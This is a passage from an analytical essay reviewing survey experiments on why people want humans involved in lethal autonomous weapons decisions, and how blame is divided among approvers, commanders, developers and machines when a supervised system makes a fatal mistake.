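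Another comment suggests a kind of accountability that the drone experiment did not test. Its writer felt that without a person watching the destruction, "you are basically washing your hands" of the pain. On this view, someone should have to face what they are doing while they do it. An approver watching the video might meet that requirement, but an officer who might later stand trial would not.

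In the drone experiment, by contrast, most people in the control group who chose the pilot wrote that they were worried about mistakes or did not trust the technology, although some thought that killing should be "done by human hands" as a matter of principle. The questions probably explain some of the difference. Rosendorf and colleagues' participants had just read that the strike might hit civilians by mistake, while Carpenter had asked about a general policy.

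Carpenter's survey also became part of a dispute over method. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, had found that people opposed autonomous weapons less when the weapons were more useful militarily than the alternatives. Carpenter criticised his approach in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), pointing out that even the undecided people in her survey leaned towards caution. Horowitz replied there that many people have no settled opinion, so their written answers may be unstable, and that moral attitudes are often unconscious and hard to put into words.

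His second point weakens the case for both the accuracy explanation and a moral rule. A participant who simply feels that a machine shouldn't kill may write about mistakes because mistakes are easier to explain. Choices between weapons are therefore better evidence than written reasons, though they show less about why people chose as they did.

### Moral conviction without a fixed rule

Someone can feel strongly that autonomous weapons are wrong and still change her mind about them. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) explain this by distinguishing whether a person holds an attitude as a moral conviction from whether the attitude concerns the weapon's inherent characteristics or its outcomes. Combining the two distinctions gives four categories of reasoning.

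Two people can be equally sure, for different reasons, that autonomous weapons are immoral. One may expect the weapons to kill more bystanders, while the other objects to a machine making the decision to kill. Evidence that the weapons spare civilians should win over the first person but not the second. Pollsters who ask only whether the weapons are morally wrong would count both people as having the same principled objection.

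Horowitz and Maxey used two waves of a large American election survey and found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had varied reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. This helps reconcile the moral language in Carpenter's survey with the large shift in the drone experiment. Someone who accepts the autonomous drone because it kills fewer civilians has a moral reason for doing so, and is not necessarily putting efficiency above morality.

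The nine-country survey's statements about lethal autonomy raise the same difficulty. Besides the statement about life and death, Jungherr and colleagues asked whether autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms and whether using them is morally unacceptable. They intended all three statements to capture opposition on principle, regardless of results. But a respondent could agree with the last two because she expects the weapons to kill the wrong people. Her agreement would show moral conviction, but not that she would oppose the weapons whatever their results.

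Rosendorf and colleagues tried to measure something closer to a rule by questioning 836 of the same participants about human dignity a month after the main experiment. One statement was that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, another was that even terrorists deserve to be treated with dignity, and a third concerned a machine that carries out executions. People with higher average scores on the three were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone.

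This is limited evidence for a moral rule, partly because the average combines the statement about who may kill with two other statements. The association also disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the American population. It was not significant among participants who had read that the autonomous drone was safer for civilians, which suggests that many people with this concern would set it aside to save lives.

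The separate survey of 1,037 people offers somewhat better evidence. In it, 41 per cent said that being killed by a computer program was less ethical than being killed by a human pilot, although 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity. About 160 participants rated the drones before choosing one. The more ethical they considered killing by computer, the more likely they were to choose the autonomous drone, even among people with similar views of its accuracy and effectiveness. The sample is small and the result is a correlation, but it suggests that people's moral view of machine killing affects their choice separately from their fear of mistakes.

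In Bigman and Gray's studies, people objected to machines making moral decisions partly because they saw machines as unable to fully think or feel, which suggests where such a view might come from.

Because the objection persisted even when decisions turned out well, Bigman and Gray conclude that people are not simply assuming that machines decide worse. But one good outcome doesn't show that a machine is reliable. Participants may think the machine took a bad risk and was lucky, as when a patient survives a reckless operation. The drone experiment is more informative because it gave participants a comparison of the drones' error rates.

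The results of Bigman and Gray's attempts to reduce the aversion also don't fit their explanation well. If people object because machines can't feel, they should object less to a machine that seems more able to feel. But when Bigman and Gray described such a machine, people objected just as much. Describing the machine as more expert did reduce the objection, but only when the description made the machine's advantage especially obvious.

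### Approval when humans already decide

Approval can make a strike seem more legitimate even when no machine chooses the target. For *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, Lushenko (2022) surveyed 555 Americans in March 2021 about a fictional country that uses a drone to kill a terrorist and also kills one civilian. Some participants read that the country lets its allies approve its drone strikes, and others read that it prefers to strike without consulting anyone. They also read that the country used drones either tactically, on the battlefield, or strategically, as a central part of its security policy. A control group read nothing about approval or how the country used drones.

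Allied approval raised the strike's moral legitimacy by nearly one point on a ten-point scale when the country used drones tactically, but by little or nothing when it used them strategically. Lushenko concludes that at least the appearance of external control can make strikes seem more legitimate.

He is right to speak of appearance, because participants read nothing about the allies rejecting or changing a strike, and the same two people died in every version. The allies' approval raised legitimacy even though nothing indicated that it had affected the result. A rule that only humans may decide to kill can't explain this, because humans decided in every version. Participants may have assumed that the allies checked the target carefully, which would fit the accuracy explanation, or they may have liked the idea that the country had to answer to somebody.

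Still, allies who approve a country's strikes are only loosely comparable to an officer who approves a machine's targets. Allies are outsiders with their own interests, whereas the officer usually belongs to the military that wants the strike. The tactical versions also described a country with fewer drones, no global network of drone bases and a preference for raids, and any of these differences might have affected how people saw the allies' role.

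*When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2018), a study of mostly civilian decisions, found no comparable benefit from human control. The researchers described 18 situations, such as sentencing criminals, and asked participants whether humans or computers should decide. They told some participants that humans could override the computer and others that humans could not. In three samples of about 100 people each, the ability to override made no significant difference to participants' preference.

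The samples were small, and the question may have hidden a real effect. A person who wants a judge to set prison sentences may give the same answer whether or not someone could overrule the computer, even if the override would make the computer more tolerable to her. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will value a human safeguard whenever they hear of one.

### How much each reason explains

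The drone experiment suggests roughly how common these motives are. About 13 per cent of participants chose the autonomous drone when it posed the same risk to civilians as the piloted one, and about 61 per cent chose it when it was modestly safer. Since the groups were otherwise similar, about half of the participants would presumably prefer a pilot at equal risk but choose the autonomous drone if it were modestly safer. About a third would keep the pilot even if he were much more likely to hit civilians.

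The half who would switch place some value on a human decision but care more about sparing civilians. The experiment can't show how much they value the human, because it counts a faint preference for the pilot the same as a strong one. The third who would not switch may include both people with a strict moral rule and people who doubted the figures.

Accuracy is therefore the best supported of the three explanations, in the sense that information about it changes people's choices most. There is also good evidence that many people prefer a human for some further reason, which may be a moral view about who should kill. The evidence that most people treat this view as an absolute rule is weak. Accountability has the least support, though the experiment tested it too weakly to rule it out.

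These motives should lead people to react differently to an approver who has only four seconds to decide. Someone who wants fewer mistakes should think she adds nothing once he learns how little time she has. Someone who wants a person to answer for the strike might be satisfied, since she has a name and a rank, unless he thinks it unfair to hold her responsible. The reaction of someone who believes that only humans may decide to kill depends on whether he thinks pressing a button when the machine prompts her counts as deciding. If he does, nominal oversight could remove his moral objection completely while doing nothing for the person worried about mistakes.

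## Where blame goes when a human supervises the machine

The person whose approval makes a strike more acceptable beforehand may also be the one people blame if it goes wrong. Suppose a commander sends a drone to kill a man in a blue hat, the software mistakes a yellow hat for a blue one, and a bystander dies. In one version, the drone attacks without supervision. In another, a lieutenant watches and could stop the attack, but her video freezes just beforehand and she sees nothing. In the last, the drone shows her the man it has targeted and waits, and she presses the button to attack.

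The commander's order, the software's error and the death are the same in each scenario. According to the blame claim, adding the lieutenant shifts blame onto her. Part of this is trivial, since people can't blame her in a scenario that doesn't include her. The claim becomes interesting if she gets a lot of blame, or if her presence reduces the blame on someone else.

### Fault, cause and legal liability

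People can agree that the lieutenant helped cause the death and still disagree about whether she was at fault. If she had not pressed the button, the man would have lived. But to blame her, people must also judge what she knew and what she could reasonably have done.

Engineers sometimes use a narrower idea of cause. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) defines a human's causal responsibility as her unique contribution to the result. If an alarm system is so much better than its operator that she should always follow it, she contributes nothing of her own, and her causal responsibility is zero. By this measure, a lieutenant ordered to approve every match has no causal responsibility, even though she fires the weapon.

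Participants in that research also tended to assign more responsibility to another person than to themselves. If the same is true of weapons, the public will hold the lieutenant more responsible than she holds herself.

Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) explains that under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders who fail to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent their subordinates' war crimes are legally liable for them. Some scholars want to apply the doctrine to military AI, according to *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*. This could make the commander legally liable for the drone's conduct, regardless of whether the public blames the lieutenant.

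A fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving test cars shows how blame, cause and liability can diverge. Bo notes in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* that American safety investigators found many contributing factors, including failings by both the safety driver and Uber. Prosecutors charged the safety driver. A criminal charge reflects what prosecutors think they can prove against a particular defendant, so it is poor evidence of how the public divides blame, even though this case looks like a moral crumple zone.

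People also distinguish between who is responsible and who should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites earlier research in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. A survey about compensation for the dead man's family would therefore not show whom people blame.

### Moving blame and adding blame

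In a hypothetical example, people rate each agent's fault for a drone strike from 1 to 7. When nobody supervises the drone, they give the commander 5, the developer 4 and the drone 3, a total of 12. When a lieutenant approves the strike, they give her 5. If the other ratings stay the same, the total rises to 17, and nobody is blamed less because of her. If the other ratings fall to 3, 2 and 2, the total stays at 12, and the blame she receives equals the amount the others no longer receive.

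When survey respondents divide 100 points of blame, researchers can't distinguish these outcomes, because every point for the lieutenant has to come from someone else. Having respondents rate each agent separately avoids this problem. Researchers can also remove one agent from the list and see where its share goes, as the mock-juror study does to examine blame that people would otherwise assign to an AI.

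Some evidence suggests that people shift blame from one agent to another. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 participants, using stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. Each story involved a human and a machine acting autonomously. In the first two studies, participants blamed an agent more if it had violated a norm, and this effect was about the same for humans and machines. In the third, when participants blamed one agent more, they blamed the other less, and this held for both the human and the machine.

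If this pattern holds for supervised weapons, people who blame the lieutenant more should blame the drone less. But two independent agents differ from an approver and her machine. If a piloted aircraft and an autonomous drone each fire on the same house, we can judge the pilot's decision without knowing what the drone did. The drone's error also gives us another explanation for the deaths, which may make the pilot seem less at fault.

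The lieutenant's job, by contrast, is to judge the drone's choice. If the drone makes no mistake, she has none to catch. If it makes a glaring one, such as targeting a child, people may blame both more, the drone for making the mistake and the lieutenant for missing it. If the mistake is subtle, they may blame both less. Blame for both could therefore rise and fall together, the opposite of what Meier and colleagues found.

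A trade-off can also change the total amount of blame. If blame for the drone fell by one point for every three points the lieutenant received, one of those three points would be transferred from the drone and the other two would be added to the total.

In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2024) found roughly that pattern with a military story. They told 282 people about a raid to capture or kill a terrorist. In the story, an officer ordered a technical operator to deploy an armed humanoid robot, which fired in unclear circumstances and killed a girl. Some participants had read that the robot was more sophisticated, and others that it was less so. The descriptions differed in the robot's sensors, navigation, target tracking and level of human oversight.

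| Agent | Blame with the less sophisticated robot | Blame with the more sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

Blame for the robot rose by 0.58 points on the seven-point scale, while blame for the two humans fell by a combined 0.18 points. Only the robot's increase was statistically significant. If these estimates are accurate, about a third of the robot's extra blame came from the humans and the rest was new. But the sample was only large enough to reliably detect changes of about half a point or more, so the study could easily have missed a smaller shift of blame away from the operator.

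Participants who blamed the officer more also tended to blame the operator more (a correlation of 0.63), so blaming one doesn't seem to have reduced blame for the other either. Some of this correlation may reflect a habit of rating everyone high or low, although blame for the robot barely correlated with blame for the operator.

*Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) suggests instead that the more sophisticated an AI system is, the more blame shifts from its human user to the system. The raid in Dawtry and Callan's study may have left less room for this shift, because the humans chose to send an armed machine into a compound with people inside, and better sensors do little to excuse that choice.

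### More machine autonomy, less blame for the operator

Zwald and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on supervised weapons. Their three American survey experiments compared levels of autonomy from full human control to full machine control. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the drone operator less if the machine was more autonomous. Interpersonal trust also fell as autonomy rose, but trust in the system's reliability hardly changed.

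This fits the blame claim in reverse, because giving a human more of the work increases the blame she receives when civilians die. It also seems to make people trust her more, so the approver who reassures the public most may also receive the most blame for a mistake.

The finding on reliability is surprising because Americans in the Nigerian drone study expected an autonomous drone to misidentify its target more often than a piloted one. They compared the two drones directly, which may have made a difference in reliability easier to imagine. If people usually think a machine is about as reliable with or without a human in control, their preference for human control probably has less to do with accuracy than the Nigerian study suggests.

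This result concerns only the operator, so people may have blamed the machine, the commander or the manufacturer instead, or they may have blamed everyone less. Someone who does less of the work is usually less at fault, so the result also doesn't show that people treat operators unfairly.

*Public Perception, Approval of and Blame Attribution in Using Military Drones*, a University of Houston thesis, reports that people tend to blame the human for collateral damage whatever the level of automation. This can be consistent with the earlier result, because blame for the operator could fall from 6 to 4 as the machine takes over and still be higher than blame for the machine. In Dawtry and Callan's raid scenario, the humans received much more blame than even the sophisticated robot.

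Research on driving shows more clearly what happens to the machine's share of the blame. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) compared a fully autonomous car with cars in which a human and a machine shared control, one driving while the other stood by to intervene.

| Who controls the car | Average blame for the machine (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 75.56 |
| Machine drives, human stands by | 59.50 |
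| Human drives, machine stands by | 48.51 |

Having a human on standby reduced blame for the machine by 16 points, or about a fifth. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) cites earlier research that fits this result, where people blamed highly autonomous machines more than supervised ones.

The reduction occurred in crashes where the driving agent made a mistake and the standby agent failed to correct it. When only one agent made a mistake, people blamed that agent equally whether it was a human or a machine. So a human's presence may reduce blame for the machine only if the human also makes a mistake.

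A standby driver can see the road for himself, has his hands near the wheel and shares the danger. The lieutenant sees only what the drone sends her, so people may be slower to conclude that she should have prevented the death.

### Who gets the blame when nobody supervises

Some philosophers think an autonomous weapon could commit a war crime for which nobody could justly be blamed, which is known as a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that neither the programmer nor the commander would have enough control over a truly autonomous weapon to be morally responsible for what it did. He argued that the machine couldn't be responsible either, because it can't suffer and so can't be punished.

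John Danaher later added the psychological claim that if people want to punish someone whenever an agent causes harm, they will keep looking for a culprit even when there is no suitable one. He called this mismatch a retribution gap and worried that people would blame the wrong person.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested whether people look for a culprit. They gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story based on Sparrow's example. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. The pilot is an experienced human called Woods in one version and EMEX2, an AI system that can make its own decisions, in the other. Participants rated the causal and then the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general on a scale from 1 to 7.

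Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions, and they readily held someone responsible. Kneer and Christen give the size of each difference in standard deviations, averaged across the three countries, in a 2023 draft of the paper.

| Whose moral responsibility | Effect of replacing the human pilot with an AI | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot | Lower | 0.89 |
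| The general | Higher | 0.65 |
| Average of the two | No significant change | 0.16 |

Respondents held the AI pilot less responsible than Woods, but its average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. In Japan, it was close to the midpoint. The general's rating rose in all three countries when he had sent the AI. Americans and Germans clearly held him responsible only in that case, while the Japanese held him responsible either way.

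This looks more like responsibility moving than disappearing. The pair's total may differ between the two versions, since a true difference of up to about 0.4 standard deviations would also fit the data. But if people had accepted Sparrow's argument, they should have rated the general and the AI near the bottom of the scale, and they did not.

Kneer and Christen misleadingly write that people partly excuse humans higher up the chain of command when those humans work with a machine. The ratings in their study show the opposite. People rated the general more responsible when he sent the AI than when he sent Woods, though less responsible for the AI's bombing than Woods was for his own. Replacing Woods with the AI therefore increases the responsibility people assign to the general but leaves no human as responsible as Woods would have been.

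The general's extra responsibility may not appear in every setting. Kneer and Christen cite a 2022 experiment by Feier and colleagues in which superiors escaped punishment more easily by delegating a task to a machine than to a human. The two results do not directly conflict, because punishing someone is different from rating his moral responsibility.

Putting a human at the controls reduces the general's responsibility. An approver might also reduce it, but probably by less, because Woods chose the target and dropped the bomb himself, whereas the lieutenant only agrees to the drone's choice.

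The bombing was also a deliberate crime, whereas the drone in our example makes a mistake that its developers might have prevented. Kneer and Christen didn't ask about developers, so their results can't show how much of the blame for such a mistake the developers would get.

### The same mistaken strike, three ways

Applying these results to the strike on the man in the yellow hat takes some guesswork, since most come from stories with a different structure. The table gives the most natural prediction from each result.

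| Evidence | Nobody supervises | The lieutenant sees nothing | The lieutenant presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwald and colleagues | Least blame for the operator | An intermediate amount | More blame for the operator |
| Kneer and Christen | Substantial responsibility for the commander and the drone | No clear prediction | Perhaps less responsibility for the commander |
| *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* | Most blame for the drone | Less for the drone if people think she should have stopped it | Less for the drone if people think she made a mistake |
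| Meier and colleagues | No prediction about a lieutenant | Less for the drone from people who blame her more | Less for the drone from people who blame her more |
| Dawtry and Callan | Somewhat more for the drone, with little change for the commander | Little change for the commander | Little change for the commander |

When nobody supervises the drone, the commander is the obvious human to blame, and the evidence suggests that people will blame both him and the drone. They may also blame humans who had no part in the decision. In the driving research, people assigned some blame to the human in a fully autonomous car, even though he had no control over it. A technician who happened to be on duty when the drone attacked might therefore get some blame, though none of the military experiments tested this.

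The studies mostly agree that the lieutenant who presses the button will receive substantial blame, and several suggest that the drone will receive less. Their results differ on the commander. Kneer and Christen's results suggest that the lieutenant could relieve him of some responsibility, as Woods did for the general. Dawtry and Callan's suggest that both might be blamed, since their participants blamed the operator almost as much as the officer who gave the order.

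Which of these happens may depend on whether people see the lieutenant as the one who killed the man or as someone helping to carry out the commander's plan. Woods defied the purpose of his mission by bombing soldiers who had surrendered, so blaming him gave people a reason to excuse the general. The lieutenant does what her commander wanted, as far as she can tell, so people can more easily blame her without excusing him.

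Blame is hardest to predict in the version where she sees nothing. Zwald and colleagues' results suggest that she will be blamed less than if she had approved the strike, because the machine acts more autonomously. But their experiments varied the machine's autonomy, and a frozen screen changes what she knows. Someone who thinks she should have aborted the attack as soon as the video froze will think she failed to intervene, much like the standby driver. Someone who thinks she had no chance to act may blame the commander for relying on a bad link or the developer for letting the drone attack without a working link.

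A better test would give each version to a different group and have everyone rate separately how much they blame the commander, the developer, the drone and, where there is one, the lieutenant. If the other three receive less blame when the lieutenant is present, she is taking blame from them. If their ratings stay the same, the public is blaming her in addition to them, and her presence doesn't protect the commander.

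## Whether people notice how little control the human has

If the insensitivity claim is true, people should accept the killing about as much, and blame the approver about as much, whether the approver had four seconds and a confidence score or a minute of clear video.

A direct test would describe the same lethal machine and the same approver to several groups, and vary only the approver's time, information or power to refuse. No published experiment seems to have done this. Jungherr and colleagues note that time pressure and complexity can make oversight of military AI more formal than meaningful, but their survey compares uses that differ in lethality and automation, without describing an approver's working conditions. In the experiments where people blamed drone operators less as autonomy rose, the descriptions varied how much of the work the machine did, not how much time, information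 or power to refuse the operator had.

The evidence therefore comes from neighbouring cases, mostly in hospitals and cars.

### Soldiers who hand over the job

The closest research on lethal force is *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024). It compares harm by a human soldier with identical harm by an autonomous robot to which a soldier had outsourced his duties, and does the same for human-driven and autonomous cars. People blamed soldiers and drivers more when they caused the harm themselves. People shifted blame to manufacturers and technology executives as the humans became less involved, or when the humans did not know about the programming that led to the harm. The pattern was the same whether participants rated each party separately or divided a fixed total of blame among them.

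This counts against the strongest version of the insensitivity claim, since people do take a soldier's ignorance into account when they know about it. But a soldier who hands over his duties leaves the decision to the machine, whereas an approver still takes part in it. People might excuse the soldier for not knowing something they would expect an approver to have found out.

Blame may also fall in a single step as the person's control shrinks. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), about 160 people read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. When the user had told it to make money by hacking, blame for the user averaged 86.7 out of 100. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, blame fell to 49.7. When the AI chose both the goal and the method, blame for the user was nearly the same, at 49.4,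 although the user had contributed even less.

These participants seem to have cared whether the human chose the harmful act, and little about other differences. If people judge strikes the same way, how much they blame the approver depends on whether they think approving a target counts as choosing it. If they do, her four seconds might not matter much to them.

A survey on surgical robots also found that blame for the human decreases but does not disappear. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* reports 2,191 responses from 78 countries to five stories in which a patient came to harm. Respondents chose who was most responsible. They picked the surgeon less often as the robot took over more of the decisions, but some still picked the surgeon when no human had any role in the decision.

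### A nurse and a triage system

The triage experiments in *In the loop, out of sync* separate a human's position from their actual control better than any other study of blame. Participants rate how much the AI system, the nurse, the IT staff and the hospital board are to blame after a misclassified patient dies.

In the first experiment, which varied only the nurse's position, participants rated her very similarly whether she had to authorise each decision or merely watched and could intervene. When she was out of the loop, their ratings of her differed from those in both other conditions by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large gap, and their ratings of the IT staff and the board differed by more than 0.73. Most likely, people blamed the nurse much less when she had no part in the decision and blamed the people above her more.

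The second experiment also varied tracking and tracing (roughly, whether the system responded to the right reasons and whether someone properly understood it).

| Agent | In the loop compared with on the loop | Out of the loop compared with the other two | Effect of failing tracking and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage system | About the same | About the same | None detected |
| Nurse | Very similar | More than 1.39 standard deviations | None detected |
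| IT staff | Very similar | More than 0.73 standard deviations | About 0.3 standard deviations more blame |
| Hospital board | Very similar | More than 0.73 standard deviations | About 0.4 standard deviations more blame |

The figures in the last column are converted from the share of variation that the researchers report, which is about 2 per cent for the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board. These effects are modest, though the researchers call them pronounced. The estimate for the nurse is close to zero, and with 520 participants, the true effect is unlikely to be larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation.

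So when the substance of control was missing, people blamed the designers and managers more but did not blame the nurse any less. This is the best evidence for the insensitivity claim as it applies to blame. It is not a close test of nominal oversight, though, because a nurse using a badly designed system may still have the same time, the same view of the patient and the same authority to overrule the machine. Someone who thinks she should have seen that the patient was gravely ill has no reason to blame her less because the IT staff did a poor job. A closer test would give her only ten seconds per patient, or let her see only the system's score.

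People may also have a good reason to judge the in-the-loop and on-the-loop nurse similarly. The researchers point out that scholars and regulators put a lot of weight on this distinction while laypeople largely ignore it. But in both versions, the nurse is there to catch the machine's mistake and doesn't, so people can reasonably find her equally at fault.

The researchers submitted this work anonymously to a 2026 conference. Markus Kneer, who co-authored the study about the surrendering soldiers, may be one of them. Bauer (2026) announced in *Talk* that Kneer would give a lecture presenting new data on the same two kinds of control. The conference abstract mentions further scenarios, which bring the total to 3,700 participants and could show whether the result holds outside triage.

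### Drivers who failed to take over

A driver supervising a partly automated car has the formal power to intervene but may have only a moment to do so. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 people to read about such a driver, Robyn. Her car drives itself successfully for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and signals her to take over immediately. She fails to take over, and the car crashes.

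Each participant read one of five versions. In one, Robyn was paying full attention. In the other four, she had been distracted either briefly or for longer, and the distraction was either deliberate, such as looking for a podcast, or unintentional, such as daydreaming. Participants rated how able she was to take control, and then how responsible she, the car and its manufacturer were, all on 100-point scales.

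Participants understood that distraction made Robyn less able to avoid the crash, but they did not blame her less for it. They blamed her more. The published regression coefficients imply roughly these averages:

| Robyn's attention | Her perceived ability to take control | Her responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Fully attentive | 75 | 73 |
| Distracted | 41 | 86 |

In every version, people blamed Robyn far more than the car or the manufacturer, and they didn't blame the car or the manufacturer any more when she was less able to act. Whether she had chosen the distraction made no significant difference either. Beckers and colleagues conclude that people blame drivers without accounting for how automation affects human attention.

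Their evidence is weaker than it looks because Robyn's distraction both reduces her control and is a fault in itself. It may have lowered blame because she was less able to react, but raised it by more because she wasn't watching the road. The researchers tried to separate the two effects statistically and found almost no link between her perceived ability to react and blame at a given level of distraction. But the experiment did not assign those perceptions at random, and it had no version in which Robyn did everything right and clearly could not have prevented the crash.

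The attentive Robyn comes closest to that, but participants thought she was fairly able to take control, so they were mostly unaware of her lack of control rather than indifferent to it. Beckers and colleagues did not tell them how badly people perform when they suddenly have to take over from automation. The few participants who mentioned such limits in their comments blamed her less. This suggests that some of the apparent insensitivity is ignorance, which better information might correct. Only 238 people remained after attention checks, and most had rarely or never driven such a car.

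*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the 2018 driving study, also found that people blame the human more when both the human and the car make a mistake. But Beckers and colleagues cite several studies in which people shifted responsibility from the driver to the vehicle or its manufacturer when the driver had no way to intervene because the car had no wheel, pedals or override button.

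### An override that nobody used

That finding raises the question of how the override itself affects blame. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues compared autonomous machines that a human could take over with otherwise similar machines without that option. Dinerstein (2024) details several of their studies in *The Illusion of Control*.

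In one experiment, 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car that swerved into traffic and badly injured two drivers. Half learned that the car could only drive itself. The others learned that it had a manual mode but the owner had chosen the autonomous one. When the car had a manual mode, people condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable, though still more liable than the owner. Similar stories about a robot surgeon, an AI radiologist and an AI stock-picker produced the same pattern.

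A further study of 454 Americans looked at why the manual mode led people to blame the human more. The mode made people see him as more of a cause of the accident and think more about how he could have prevented it, and both judgments were associated with more blame. People still blamed him more after learning that the AI made fewer mistakes than humans, which made leaving it in charge the sensible choice.

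Arnestad and colleagues remark that a manual mode is often an illusion of control because humans lack the time or ability to use it. That is probably true of many real machines, but their experiments, as Dinerstein describes them, varied whether the manual mode existed, not how usable it was. Participants may have blamed the owner for a decision he made before the journey, when he had plenty of time and could easily have chosen to drive. An approver can accept or refuse the machine's target, but she usually can't take over the search and find a better one.

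In another of the studies, most of 97 Americans offered two autonomous cars still preferred the one with a manual override, although it cost 10 per cent more and the autonomous mode drove better than they would. The same feature therefore made the machine more attractive and its user more blameworthy, as the acceptance and blame claims together predict for an approver.

### How little control is enough

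Wanting an override doesn't show how much control people want. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) measured this for a different kind of decision. Participants predicted real high-school students' percentile scores on a maths test. They could make their own forecasts or use those of a statistical model, and they earned more for accuracy. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

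In a first study of 288 people, 32 per cent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it, and 73 per cent did when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

The second study, with 816 people, shrank the permitted adjustment.

| Permitted change to each forecast | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
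| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

Adjusting every forecast by 2 percentiles in the right direction would remove at most about a ninth of the model's average error. Yet allowing people to adjust forecasts by that much raised use of the model by 21 percentage points, and raising the limit to 10 percentiles added only another 3. The samples were too small to rule out a true difference of around 12 points between the smallest and largest limits. Even so, most of the increase came from having any control at all. Participants didn't use all the freedom they had, and those limited to 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by 1.33 on average.

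Misunderstanding can't easily explain this result, because participants had to type out a sentence describing what they could change. They knew they had very little control and were content with it. In that respect, the study tests insensitivity to the amount of control more cleanly than any of the studies of blame.

It is also the furthest from war, since the participants held the control themselves and the worst outcome was a smaller bonus. People who like having a small say in their own forecasts may see no value in a stranger having a small say over a strike. Nor was the preference specific to machines. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, whereas a human approver is supposed to reassure people because a machine is involved. And in the study of 18 mostly civilian decisions, telling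 people that humans could override a computer did not increase their preference for it.

### How responsible the overseer feels

The approver may see what she did differently than the public does. In *Don't blame me*, Faas and colleagues had 274 participants watch ten videos from an autonomous delivery drone. Each video showed a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and participants had seven seconds to choose a response. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI system greyed out those it classified as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one. They could also reject every action.

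After the last trial, in which every action led to a crash, participants rated their own responsibility. Those with only one selectable action felt much less responsible than the rest. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood the situation less well. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six.

How responsible participants felt thus depended on whether they had a choice, and hardly at all on how much choice they had. People's choices in the forecasting study followed a similar pattern. Faas and colleagues take their result to mean that people feel responsible if they have a meaningful choice. But no action participants could take would have prevented the final crash. If they were thinking mainly of that crash, having a second action restored their feeling of responsibility without giving them any more control over the outcome. They may also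 have been thinking of earlier trials, in which a better choice would have saved the drone.

The group with one action made the best decisions, because the AI's recommendation was always right. Adding a second action removed that advantage. The researchers worry that designers could add pseudo-choices to keep overseers feeling responsible, and a second button on a targeting screen would be easy to add.

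The participant with one action had roughly an approver's job, since she could accept or reject the machine's recommendation. She almost never rejected it, and participants overall turned down all the actions in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. However, refusing a strike may feel like more of a choice to an approver, because it leaves the target alive, whereas rejecting the action left the drone in trouble.

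Research on military-style hierarchies suggests that people feel less responsible for a decision they pass on than for one they make. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, participants rated their responsibility for the effects of orders on a victim at an average of 81 to 82 per cent when they gave the orders and 56 per cent when they only relayed them. Whether a human or a robot carried out the order made no clear difference. Someone who approves a machine's decision might likewise feel only partly responsible if she feels that she is relaying it.

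None of this shows how much outsiders would blame the approver. The people who judged the nurse had not been in her position, and participants in the drone study were judging themselves. Faas and colleagues also asked their participants about the other parties. Ratings of the AI's developer did not differ between the groups. For the AI itself, the abstract reports no change, but the results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups, so that finding is best set aside. If an approver with no real choice feels excused but the public still blames her, she will think she is taking the blame for someone else's machine.

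### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this situation. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human absorbs the moral and legal damage, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on the operators, even though the design of the automation had shaped what they could see and do.

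An approver is in a moral crumple zone in the full sense if she has little control but gets much of the blame, so that others get less. Historical cases can show that this happens, but not how much of her blame others would have received without her. The experiments help estimate that amount, but their results conflict.

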